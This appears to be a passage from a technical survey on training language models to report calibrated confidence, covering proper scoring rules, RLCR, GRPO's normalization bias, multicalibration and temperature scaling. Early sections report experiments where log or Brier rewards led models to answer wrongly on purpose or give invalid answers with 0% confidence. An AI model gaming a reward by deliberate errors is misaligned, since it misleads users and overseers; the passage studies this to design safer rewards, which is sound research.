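Since the log version of the reward favours deliberate errors on hard questions, Damani and colleagues designed a task in which the model would nearly always be unsure. It saw up to five random draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. It could also give an invalid answer, −1, with 0% confidence. The model trained with the Brier version made real predictions, was right 34% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. The model trained with the log version answered −1 almost every time and was never right.

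On HotpotQA, however, the log version worked reasonably well. Its accuracy was 59.5% and its ECE 0.07, both slightly worse than the Brier version's, and the researchers found no sign of deliberate errors. They suggest that such errors depend on the questions and the size of the model.

Tan and colleagues found clearer evidence in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on HotpotQA questions with some sources missing. They divided the test questions by difficulty.

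| Reward | A deliberate error pays if the chance of being right is below | Accuracy: easy | Accuracy: medium | Accuracy: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | never | 63% | 43% | 21% |
| Correctness and Brier | never | 63% | 42% | 20% |
| Correctness and double Brier | 50% | 53% | 23% | 10% |
| Correctness and log | 65% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Correctness and log at about a fifth of the weight | about 1% | 63% | 42% | 21% |

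Consistent with the theory, accuracy fell by the largest proportion on the hard questions, and it fell further under the log score, which rewards deliberate errors over a wider range. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The double Brier reward and the full log reward both reduced accuracy almost to zero on DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, but reduced it by at most about six points on an easier mathematics set.

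The last row multiplies the log score by 1/ln 202, or 0.19, which is equivalent to weighting correctness by about 5.3. This weight on correctness satisfies the general condition when confidence lies between about 0.5% and 99.5%. Accuracy did not fall, even though the researchers did not enforce those limits. A developer can therefore keep the log score if the weight on that score is small enough.

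One result fits the theory less well. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, which is the strictly proper average of Kalai and colleagues' gradings from the previous section. A deliberate error never increases the expected reward under this rule, and accuracy did not drop much on most sets. On DeepMath, however, accuracy was 23% to 33%, compared with 39% to 53% under the correctness reward. This may be because the rule gives little reward for attempting hard questions. If the model states its confidence honestly, an answer with a 40% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.09, compared with 0.16 under RLCR and 0.40 under the correctness reward.

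The choice among safe rewards also influenced whether the remaining errors in confidence were too high or too low. All the rules that Tan and colleagues designed make honest confidence optimal, but some penalize overconfidence more than underconfidence, and others do the reverse. Models trained with rules that penalize overconfidence less tended to be more overconfident, except for one model that often failed to write its answers in the required format.

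### Rewarding only the confidence

Two earlier methods use a proper score without a correctness reward. *SaySelf* (2024) fine-tunes a model, then applies reinforcement learning with a reward based on the Brier score. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) uses the log score, clipped to avoid infinite penalties. Its reward is highest when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it does not favour right answers over wrong ones.

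Damani and colleagues' experiment with the Brier reward alone adapted these methods to a model that reasons before answering, and accuracy fell to zero. The result shows what the incentive can lead to, but it doesn't show that either original method caused such a collapse. They also tried a safer version, based on a finding they credit to the *Rewarding Doubt* project, in which the Brier reward trains only the text after the answer. The reward then no longer trains the model to choose a different answer, which largely restores the assumption that the forecaster cannot influence the event.

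| Reward | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, whole response | 0% | 0.00 | – |
| Brier, text after the answer | 62.0% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Correctness, with half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

The safer version preserved accuracy and reduced the ECE to 0.08, but its confidence was barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Damani and colleagues offer two possible explanations. An earlier round of reinforcement learning may have left the model a poor starting point, and learning to answer and to judge answers at the same time may help with both.

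The reward in the third row of the table is 1 point for a right answer, none for a wrong one and half a point for "I don't know". To maximize its expected score, the model needs to know only whether its chance of being right is above 50%, so this reward, like others with a single threshold, is proper but not strictly proper. The model's high ECE is therefore unsurprising, although the researchers could measure its confidence only by forbidding it to abstain.

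*RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the correctness reward and the Brier score, but it takes confidence from the reasoning as well as the final answer. Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Zhang and colleagues that applies the log score to each sentence of a longer text, based on whether a judge finds the sentence factually correct.

They also criticize a 2026 method by Ma and colleagues for not using a proper score. The method penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The criticism would be decisive if that measure were 1 or 0 for a single answer, since the penalty would then be the absolute-value score. It is weaker if the measure averages over many similar answers. If that average is close to the actual chance of being right, the penalty is smallest when the stated confidence is also close to that chance.

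### Several answers at once

RLCR trains a model to give only its most likely answer, but a doctor who suspects appendicitis may also want to consider a kidney stone. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss over all K answers.

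Each answer then contributes c − (q − c)²/K. For a list of three, the expected contribution of an answer with honest confidence is p − p(1 − p)/3, which always rises with p, so deliberate errors don't increase the expected reward. Correctness also has three times the weight relative to the Brier score that it has in RLCR.

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared it with a version trained by ordinary RLCR to give one. The table shows the accuracy and ECE of the first answer on the list, usually the one the model rates most likely.

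| Questions | Accuracy: one answer | Accuracy: three answers | ECE: one answer | ECE: three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus (medical diagnosis) | 55% | 43% | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA with missing paragraphs | 17% | 19% | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| MBPP (programming) | 27% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.37 |

On DDXPlus, where several diagnoses can count as correct, the first answer became less accurate, although its confidence remained well calibrated. But the list contained more correct diagnoses than three separate responses from the single-answer model, because those responses often repeated one another. The list also took less than half as many tokens to produce. On the programming problems, both accuracy and calibration improved, but the ECE was still very high, at 0.37.

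Calibration became worse on HotpotQA, where each question has only one right answer. The model also earned a separate reward for following the required format, which it lost if its three confidences added up to more than 1. This rule directly encouraged the model to obey one of the laws of probability. But the confidences strongly tended to add up to exactly 1, as if one of the three answers had to be right, even though the right answer was among them less than 30% of the time. The Brier score penalizes this, and the best confidences would usually have a much lower total. Puri and colleagues say that the model could in principle have learned this by trying lower totals during training, but did not.

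## How the learning algorithm can change what the score rewards

A strictly proper reward favours honest confidence because honest reports have the highest expected reward. In training, however, the learning algorithm adjusts the model's parameters after scoring only a few sampled responses, so it favours honest reports only if these adjustments raise the expected reward on average. One widely used algorithm includes a step that violates this condition for some kinds of forecast.

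### From rewards to updates

Policy-gradient algorithms compare the reward for each response with a baseline. They make the response more likely if its reward is above the baseline and less likely if below, in proportion to the difference, called the advantage. If the baseline does not depend on the response, the average update points in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, so a strictly proper score still favors calibrated confidence.

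Some algorithms train a second model to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids that expense by comparing several responses to the same question:

1. Sample a group of responses.
2. Give each response a reward.
3. Subtract the group's mean reward from each reward.
4. Divide the results by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
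5. Use these figures as the advantages.

The third step is harmless. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) show in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that it shrinks the average advantage slightly, by the same factor for every response. The fourth step keeps updates similar in size whether the rewards differ by a lot or a little, but a proper score relies on the size of those differences to keep reports honest.

### Forecasts of one shared event

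Suppose a model forecasts the chance of rain for a type of day that is wet 70% of the time, and its reward is the negative of the Brier loss. It samples two forecasts for the same day, 70% and 80%.

| | If it rains | If it stays dry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for 80% | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.22 |
| Advantage of 80% after subtracting the mean | +0.025 | −0.075 | −0.005 |
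| Advantage of 80% after dividing as well | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

The model correctly learns to avoid 80% without the division, but the division makes it learn to prefer 80%. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The model learns to prefer 80% because that forecast gets the higher reward on wet days, which outnumber the dry days when it gets the lower one.

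The same thing happens in larger groups when the reports lie close together. Let p be the actual frequency of the event, q̄ the group's average report and qᵢ one of its reports. For a small difference between qᵢ and q̄, the difference in reward is the slope of the reward times qᵢ − q̄. By Schervish's equations, that slope is (1 − q̄)w(q̄) if the event happens and −q̄·w(q̄) if it does not. After subtracting the mean, the average advantage is therefore about

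[p(1 − q̄) − (1 − p)q̄] · w(q̄) · (qᵢ − q̄) = (p − q̄) · w(q̄) · (qᵢ − q̄).

This favours higher reports when the group is below p and lower reports when it is above p, so the reports settle at p.

Now let d be the standard deviation of the reports. The standard deviation of the rewards is (1 − q̄)w(q̄)d if the event happens and q̄·w(q̄)d if it does not. Dividing by it removes the size of the slope and leaves only its sign, so the average advantage becomes

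[p − (1 − p)] · (qᵢ − q̄)/d = (2p − 1) · (qᵢ − q̄)/d.

The factor 2p − 1 does not depend on the group's current reports. If the event happens more than half the time, the model learns to raise its reports even when they are already at 98%. If it happens less than half the time, the model learns to lower them towards 0. The absolute-value rule also pushes reports to the extremes, since its expected reward has the same slope of 2p − 1. Choosing another strictly proper rule would not help, because w cancels out. The skill score discussed earlier was improper for a similar reason, since it also divided the score by a number that depended on the outcome.

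The distortion is smaller when the reports are widely spread. Bereket and Leskovec show that, for large groups, the division approximately multiplies the odds of the event by the ratio of the rewards' standard deviation when the event does not happen to their standard deviation when it does. If the reports are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this ratio is 1 and there is no distortion. If they cluster around q̄, the ratio is q̄/(1 − q̄). A model whose reports cluster at an honest 70% therefore learns as if the event had a probability of 84%. Once its reports cluster at 84%, it learns as if the probability were 93%, and so on.

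*AlphaBet* (2026), which trains models to forecast events, gives a similar result for events with several outcomes. Subtracting the mean from the rewards preserves the direction of the average update. Also dividing by their standard deviation keeps the honest forecast as the target only if that standard deviation is the same under every outcome.

### Bereket and Leskovec's experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested the effect on artificial data. They assigned 10,000 yes-or-no questions to 20 categories, drew each category's true frequency of "yes" uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and drew the answers at random according to those frequencies. The model was a table that gave, for each category, the probability of choosing each of 99 forecasts, from 1% to 99%. The reward was minus the log score.

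They then trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on results from a real experiment in which biologists reduced the activity of individual genes in cells. The model had to forecast whether reducing a given gene's activity would strongly affect a particular pattern of gene activity. Half the examples showed a strong effect, and the test genes were not in the training data.

The researchers compared GRPO with the division, GRPO without it, and two other algorithms that do not divide, PPO and RLOO. PPO estimates the baseline with a second model, and RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group.

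| Algorithm | Artificial data: ECE | Artificial data: AUROC | Gene experiment: ECE | Gene experiment: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 |
| GRPO without division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.040 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 |

On the artificial data, GRPO's forecasts ended at 99% for categories with a true frequency above one half and at 1% for the others, as the derivation predicts. The ECE was also as large as expected. If true frequencies are spread evenly, those above one half average 75%, so a forecast of 99% is on average 24 points too high.

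Accuracy would not have revealed the problem. When the researchers counted any forecast above 50% as a "yes", all four methods were right about 75% of the time on the artificial data and 67–68% on the gene experiment. The sign of trouble was the reward on separate validation data, which began to fall early in the GRPO run. Bereket and Leskovec still evaluated a late version of that model to see where training led. A developer who stopped training when the reward fell might have avoided part of the damage.

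They also ruled out clipping as the cause. Clipping is a common limit on how far one update can change the model, and changing its threshold made almost no difference on the artificial data. They calculated advantages for the Brier score without training a model, found the same bias, and conjectured that it affects strictly proper rules in general. The derivation above supports the conjecture for smooth rules when the reports are close together.

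### When each response has its own answer

Suppose a model answers a trivia question correctly in 70% of its responses. A large group of responses to that question will then be about 70% right and 30% wrong, and GRPO divides all their rewards by the same number. This changes the size of the updates for that question but not the best confidence to state. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) discusses an earlier finding that the division also gives extra weight to questions that a model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, because their rewards vary little.

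The original problem returns whenever all the responses in a group are right or all are wrong. If each response has an independent 70% chance of being right, all of them will be right in 24% of groups of four, but in only about one in 90,000 groups of 32. A larger group does not help if the model gives the same answer every time, because its confidence is then a forecast of one shared event, whether that answer is right.

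Damani and colleagues trained RLCR with groups of 32 and did not divide each question's rewards by their spread (Appendix B.2). They suggest that leaving out this division might help the model learn from examples on which it is extremely miscalibrated. They took the change from *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), which trained models to forecast real events. Overconfident forecasts there usually bring small gains and occasionally large losses, and the division hides this difference in size.

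The division can also cancel the effect of the thresholds in Kalai and colleagues' gradings. If half the responses in a group are right and half are wrong, the right ones get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point or 9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) finds this flaw in earlier work on training models to meet a stated confidence target, and likewise removes the division. The problem can remain even when some responses abstain. In a group with one answer and one abstention, the answer gets +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, so the model learns to answer whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right, even if the stated threshold is 90%.

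### A reward that depends on its algorithm

In another case, the learning algorithm turns a reward that is not proper into the Brier score. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) discusses this case for small models that choose among listed options, such as the offices that could handle a letter from a court. The model gives each option a probability and picks option a with that probability, p_a. Its reward is c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong.

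A basic policy-gradient update multiplies the reward by the slope of ln p_a, which is the slope of p_a divided by p_a. Since the model picks option a with probability p_a, the two factors cancel. Writing ∇ for the slope with respect to the model's parameters, the average update is

Σ p_a(c_a − p_a) ∇ln p_a = Σ (c_a − p_a) ∇p_a = −½ ∇ Σ (p_a − c_a)².

The last sum is the Brier score over all the options, so the model reduces its Brier loss at half the usual rate. For example, suppose it rains on 70% of days and the model gives rain a probability of 80%. When the model picks "rain", its average reward is 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1, and when it picks "dry", its average reward is 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1. The model therefore learns to lower its probability of rain to 70%.

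Yet 70% does not maximize the expected reward. At 70% the expected reward is 0, while at 60% it is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. A forecaster who chose her probability to maximize this reward would say 60%. The update leads to 70% because it treats each reward as a fixed number, even though changing p_a also changes the reward. GRPO's division would push the model towards certainty again, because the two options have equal and opposite rewards on any given day and the division would remove their size.

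When Antunes and colleagues know the right option, they train directly on the log and Brier scores instead of using this reward. This avoids the noise from sampling. Reinforcement learning is useful when the only feedback is about the chosen option. For instance, an office may report that a letter was not meant for it without knowing where the letter should have gone.

### Too little variety in stated confidence

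An update can point in the right direction and still be too small to have much effect. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten responses per question from three models before any confidence training. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and the stated values clustered around a few high numbers even when the answers were wrong.

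Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence figures that a model writes. Wang and colleagues show that the average push towards a figure equals the probability of writing it times the difference between its expected reward and the model's average reward. Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right, and the model writes 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 responses and 60% in the remaining one. Under the Brier reward, the push towards 60% is 0.01 × 0.121 = 0.0012. If the model wrote the two figures equally often, the push would be about 25 times as large.

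When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its confidence was no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The model mostly shifted probability among a few common confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on one set of mathematics problems than on an easier set, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model on a wider range of confidence figures before reinforcement learning begins. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question and give each response a target halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the response's own correctness. If the success rate is 70%, right responses get a target of 85% and wrong ones get 35%. These targets still average 70%, so the best single figure for the question under a strictly proper score is still 70%. But 61%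 of the targets were 0% or 100%, so the researchers drew equal numbers of examples for each target value. Their proof does not cover this sampling, but calibration remained about as good in their tests.

Starting RLCR from CalibSFT reduced its average ECE from 0.145 to 0.086 on mathematics and from 0.312 to 0.182 on other kinds of questions. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both. Calibration also improved for the four other reinforcement-learning methods tested.

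### Training answers and confidence separately

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration interfere with each other. Suppose a model is overconfident, but its more confident responses are more often correct. Making correct responses more likely then also makes confident responses more likely, which raises average confidence when it needs to fall. They prove that under these conditions the updates for accuracy and calibration point in partly opposite directions. The result concerns the path of training, not which response earns the highest expected reward.

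Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and a separate reward only to the words that state confidence. They tested it on Qwen3-8B with five sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness reward | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without the separation | 57.3% | 0.258 |

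Comparing the last two rows gives the best evidence of interference, since removing the separation made both accuracy and calibration worse. The evidence that RLCR reduces accuracy is weaker. When both models stated their confidence, RLCR's accuracy was only 0.9 points below that of the model trained for correctness alone. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when its confidence came from token probabilities instead, so stating a confidence may itself have lowered its accuracy.

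DCPO's confidence reward is the absolute-difference penalty that Tan and colleagues criticized. Their criticism holds because DCPO's target, like CalibSFT's, mixes the success rate with the response's own correctness. With equal weights and a success rate of 70%, the target is 85% for a right response and 35% for a wrong one. A model that can't tell which of its responses are right does best by always stating 85%, the more common target. The average difference is then 0.15, compared with 0.21 if it always states 70%. Squared differences would make 70% the best report. DCPO's low ECE shows that separating the two rewards can help even when the confidence reward is flawed, but it isn't a reason to keep using absolute differences.

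*Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi et al., 2026) also separates the parameters. The language model learns only from the correctness reward. A small second network takes the model's internal activity during answering as input and learns to predict whether the answer is right. It trains directly on the squared error of that prediction, which is the Brier score, without policy gradients or group comparisons. This network cannot change the answer, so it has no incentive to produce deliberate errors.

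On five sets of mathematics problems, the second network had an ECE of 0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO. RLCR's accuracy was 9.9 points lower than the separately trained model's, and DCPO's was 5.0 points lower. The DCPO result conflicts with Ma and colleagues' finding that DCPO preserves accuracy, although both teams trained Qwen3-8B on the same collection of problems. Four of the five test sets have 45 problems or fewer, so the exact gaps are uncertain. Ni and colleagues' method requires access to the model's internal activity and does not improve the confidence that the model itself writes.

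## Limited models, limited data and changed domains

A strictly proper score guarantees calibrated reports only if the model can state any probability for any input and training minimizes the average loss over all the cases the model will be used on. In practice, a model can represent only some functions, it learns from a finite set of examples, and people then use it on questions unlike those examples.

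### When the model cannot express the true probabilities

Suppose a model must report w·x, where x is a number it observes and w is the only thing training can adjust. The number x is 1 or 2 equally often, and the event has a 60% chance either way. The model should say 60% in both cases, but no w allows this, because the second report is always double the first. The average Brier loss is

0.24 + ½(0.6 − w)² + ½(0.6 − 2w)²,

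which is lowest at w = 0.36. The model then reports 36% when x is 1 and 72% when x is 2. Both reports are miscalibrated, with an ECE of 0.18, although training has found the best possible w. Setting w to 0.3 would make the second report correct, but it would raise the loss from 0.276 to 0.285 because the first report would be even further off.

The best function here also depends on the choice of rule, whereas all strictly proper rules have the same best function if every function is available. The log score is best when w is about 0.355, which gives reports of 35.5% and 71%.

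A model can also fail to learn a calibrated function that it is able to express. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, in which the log odds of an event change linearly with the input. The event happens in half the cases. The input x is spread evenly between −1 and 3 when the event happens, and between −3 and 1 when it does not. Logistic regression could predict 50% for every x, which would be perfectly calibrated, but a rising curve has a lower log loss. The best curve reaches about 81% at x = 1, although the event happens half the time just below that point and always happens just above it.

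### Measuring miscalibration by what a re-mapping would gain

Błasiok and colleagues extend their relabelling test for perfect calibration to nearly calibrated functions, which requires a measure of calibration error that is less erratic than the ECE. Suppose a model gives a 49% chance of rain before every dry day and a 51% chance before every wet one, and the two kinds of day are equally common. Its ECE is 0.49 if the two forecasts are grouped separately. Changing every forecast to 50% would move each by only one percentage point but reduce the ECE to 0.

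The smooth calibration error avoids such jumps. It is based on a weighted average of the errors, where the error in each case is the outcome minus the report, multiplied by a weight between −1 and 1 that depends on the report. The smooth calibration error is the largest average that any choice of weights can produce, provided the weights for two reports never differ by more than the reports themselves. Reports of 49% and 51% can have weights at most 0.02 apart, so the smooth calibration error in the example is ½ × 0.49 × 0.02 = 0.0049.

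The other quantity, the post-processing gap, is the most that a re-mapping could reduce the average Brier loss. A re-mapping adds a correction to each report, and the corrections must vary as gradually as the weights. Write e for the smooth calibration error. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

e² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2e.

The proof is short. If h is the correction, expanding the square shows that the re-mapping reduces the loss by

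2 × average of (error × h) − average of h².

The first term is at most 2e, which gives the upper limit. The lower limit comes from setting the correction to e times the weights that produce e. The first term is then 2e² and the second is at most e², so the reduction is at least e².

In the w·x example, e is 0.082. Re-mapping both reports to 60% is just gradual enough to qualify, and it reduces the loss by 0.036, which is between the limits of 0.007 and 0.163.

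For the log score, the relation holds only if the corrections apply to the log odds and the measure of calibration error changes in the same way. Suppose two equally common kinds of event have chances of 10% and 90%, and a model gives them probabilities very close to 0 and 1. The smooth calibration error is about 0.05, but the possible reduction in log loss grows without limit as the model's probabilities approach 0 and 1.

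A small smooth calibration error means roughly that the reports are close to some calibrated set of reports, but it does not protect everyone who acts on them. Suppose the model says 49% before wet days and 51% before dry ones. The smooth calibration error is about 0.005, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the report is above 50% is wrong every day, and would be right every day if the reports were swapped. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*, show that such cases exist however small the error is. They also extend an earlier result that adding random noise to the reports limits the harm to such decisions. A random shift of up to seven points either way would make the umbrella decision right on 43% of days, not far below the 50% expected with a model that always said 50%.

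### Why a well-trained network may leave little to gain

The w·x model and logistic regression cannot freely re-map their own reports, so both can miss an easy improvement. A neural network can carry out a gradual re-mapping with a few extra layers. Błasiok and colleagues argue that if such a re-mapping would noticeably reduce a network's loss on new data, further training would probably have produced it, or the developers would have added a layer and trained again. A state-of-the-art network should therefore have a small post-processing gap, and so a small calibration error, even if its loss is far from the lowest possible.

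Błasiok and colleagues prove a version of this argument for training that minimizes the Brier loss plus λ times the function's complexity. If the family of functions contains every re-mapped version of its members, and re-mapping adds at most 1 to the complexity, the best function has a post-processing gap of at most λ. Its smooth calibration error is then at most √λ, or 0.01 if λ is 0.0001. Ordinary training doesn't explicitly include such a penalty, although some theorists think it behaves as if it did. Błasiok and colleagues call the connection to real networks heuristic and say they have no complete proof that the usual training methods produce calibrated networks.

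### Calibration within groups

A model can be calibrated overall yet badly wrong about particular groups. Suppose an event has a 90% chance in one group and a 30% chance in another of the same size. A model that always reports 60% is calibrated on the whole population, but it is 30 points off in each group. *Multicalibration* requires reports to be calibrated within every group in a large collection.

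Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*, measure multicalibration over all the groups that a network with k nodes could pick out. They prove that, for any tolerance α, a network whose average Brier loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size has a multicalibration error of at most √(α + ε), except at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. With k = 100 and α = 0.01, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size has an error of at most 0.1, except at no more than 10,200 sizes.

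The reasoning resembles the argument about re-mapping. If a network has an error of γ on some group, adding a correction for that group lowers its Brier loss by at least γ² and requires only about k more nodes. The lowest achievable loss starts at 1 or less and can't fall below 0, so k more nodes can reduce it by more than α at only a limited number of sizes. At any other size, a network whose loss is close to the lowest for its size can't have a large error on any group.

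The theorem does not require that networks can express the true probabilities, and it extends to other proper losses. But it assumes that training comes close to the lowest possible average loss over the whole population, which is much stronger than assuming that no simple re-mapping would help. It does not show how to find such a network or how many examples this would take. The guarantee is also weak for small groups, because the error is averaged over everyone. A bound of 0.1 allows an average gap of 50 percentage points within a group that makes up a fifth of the population. A small penalty on each additional node removes the problem of unlucky sizes.

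*Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) objects that the theorem relies on minimizing the loss over a family of functions too complex to search. In the paper's experiments, minimizing the loss often failed to produce multicalibration, but a separate correction afterwards reliably did.

### Learning from a finite sample

All these results concern the average loss over the whole population, but training can only reduce the loss on the examples it has. Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, adapt the theorem about penalized training to a sample of n examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smooth calibration error on new cases is at most

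√(λ + optimization error) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

where λ is the strength of the penalty, the optimization error is how far training stopped from the best result on the sample, and R measures how well the family of functions can match random labels. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is only 0.012. The difficulty is R. If a family can match any labels whatsoever, R is 1/2 and the middle term is 3, so the bound is useless, since the smooth calibration error can't exceed 1. Many large networks can fit their training data this closely.

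The bound also requires that re-mapping the predictions of any model in the family gives another model in the family. Fujisawa and Futami study kernel methods, which make predictions from the similarity between a new case and the training examples. The requirement holds for one common kernel when the input is a single number, as it is when a developer recalibrates another model's reports. It fails for that kernel when the input is several numbers, and for the other standard kernel they examine. Fujisawa and Futami prove weaker guarantees for those cases but none for neural networks.

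In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) showed how serious the problem of limited data had become. Research from 2005 had found neural networks generally well calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. LeNet's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence far exceeded its accuracy.

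Both networks learned from a strictly proper score, so the rule doesn't explain the difference. Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still lower its log loss on them by becoming more confident. Suppose a network correctly classifies every training image and 73% of new ones, assigns the same confidence to every answer, and is scored on whether that answer is right.

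| Stated confidence | Log loss on training images | Log loss on new images |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.70 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.25 |

Training pushes this network towards 99%, although 73% would be best on new images. Guo and colleagues saw a similar effect late in the ResNet's training, when its log loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have kept training. Deeper and wider networks tended to have a higher ECE. Strengthening the penalty on large parameters reduced the ECE, even well beyond the point where accuracy was best. Guo and colleagues do not claim to have proved that any of these factors causes miscalibration.

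Błasiok and colleagues use the same point to explain why newer models can be better calibrated. The older image networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so a low training loss was weak evidence of a low loss on new images. Many language models make only about one pass through an enormous body of text in pretraining, so their loss on that text is close to their loss on new text. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, regardless of their accuracy.

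### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling, a very simple correction, usually worked best. It divides all of a network's raw scores for the possible answers by one number, the temperature T, before they are turned into probabilities. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest log loss on examples kept out of training. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme, and one below 1 makes them more extreme.

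Suppose a network chooses between two options, always with 99% confidence, and is right 80% of the time. Its log odds are ln 99 = 4.60, while those of an 80% forecast are ln 4 = 1.39. The best temperature is therefore 4.60/1.39 = 3.3, which turns every 99% into 80% and cuts the log loss from 0.93 to 0.50 without changing which option the network chooses.

Temperature scaling re-maps reports using a single adjustable number, so it can't correct every kind of error. With two options, it moves all reports towards 50% or all of them away from 50%, so no temperature could raise the 36% in the w·x example to 60%. Platt scaling, the older method from which temperature scaling derives, multiplies the log odds by one number and adds another, and could correct both of that model's reports.

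Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that three newer image networks, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident rather than overconfident on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so the newer network's confidence was easy to correct even though it started out worse. The pattern did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, were better calibrated than transformers in both generations.

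Post-trained language models still tend to be overconfident. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested how well such models judge whether content breaks safety rules, and measured their confidence from token probabilities. The best temperature ranged from 2.7 for an OLMo model to 9.0 for a Llama model. For a choice between two options, these temperatures would lower a confidence of 99% to 85% and 62%, respectively. Fitting one temperature per model reduced each model's ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

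Temperature scaling leaves the order of the confidence figures unchanged, so it can't help a developer decide which judgements to send to a human reviewer. In the same tests, withholding the least confident half of the judgements worked better than withholding a random half for every model, with or without temperature scaling. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found the same limit when models judged whether one thing directly causes another. A higher temperature improved the ECE and Brier score of Gemma-31B, but the model still favoured the wrong answer wherever it had done so before.

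### When the domain changes

Guo and colleagues assume that the training examples, the examples used to fit the temperature and the test cases all come from the same distribution. A low average loss on one distribution does not guarantee a low loss on another. In the two-group example, a model that always reports 60% is calibrated while the groups are equally common. If the second group grows to 80% of the population, the event's overall frequency falls to 42%, and the model is 18 points overconfident even though the chances within each group have not changed.

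A multicalibrated model would report 90% for one group and 30% for the other, and would stay calibrated whatever the mix of the two groups. But this protects only against changes in how common the groups are. If the chance within the second group rises from 30% to 50%, no one could detect the change from the model's reports on the old population.

The same condition applies to language models. Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation of calibration requires that no simple adjustment can reduce the model's loss on any single set of test questions. A low loss on the pretraining text as a whole is not enough, because overconfidence on trivia and underconfidence on arithmetic could cancel out. The researchers think this condition is plausible for kinds of questions that make up a reasonable share of the training text, which excludes unusual or new ones.

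Recalibration can even make a model's calibration worse. Suppose a developer applies the temperature of 3.3 to an easier set of questions, on which the model's 99% answers are right 95% of the time. The temperature lowers the model's confidence in those answers to about 80%, so it goes from 4 points overconfident to 15 points underconfident.

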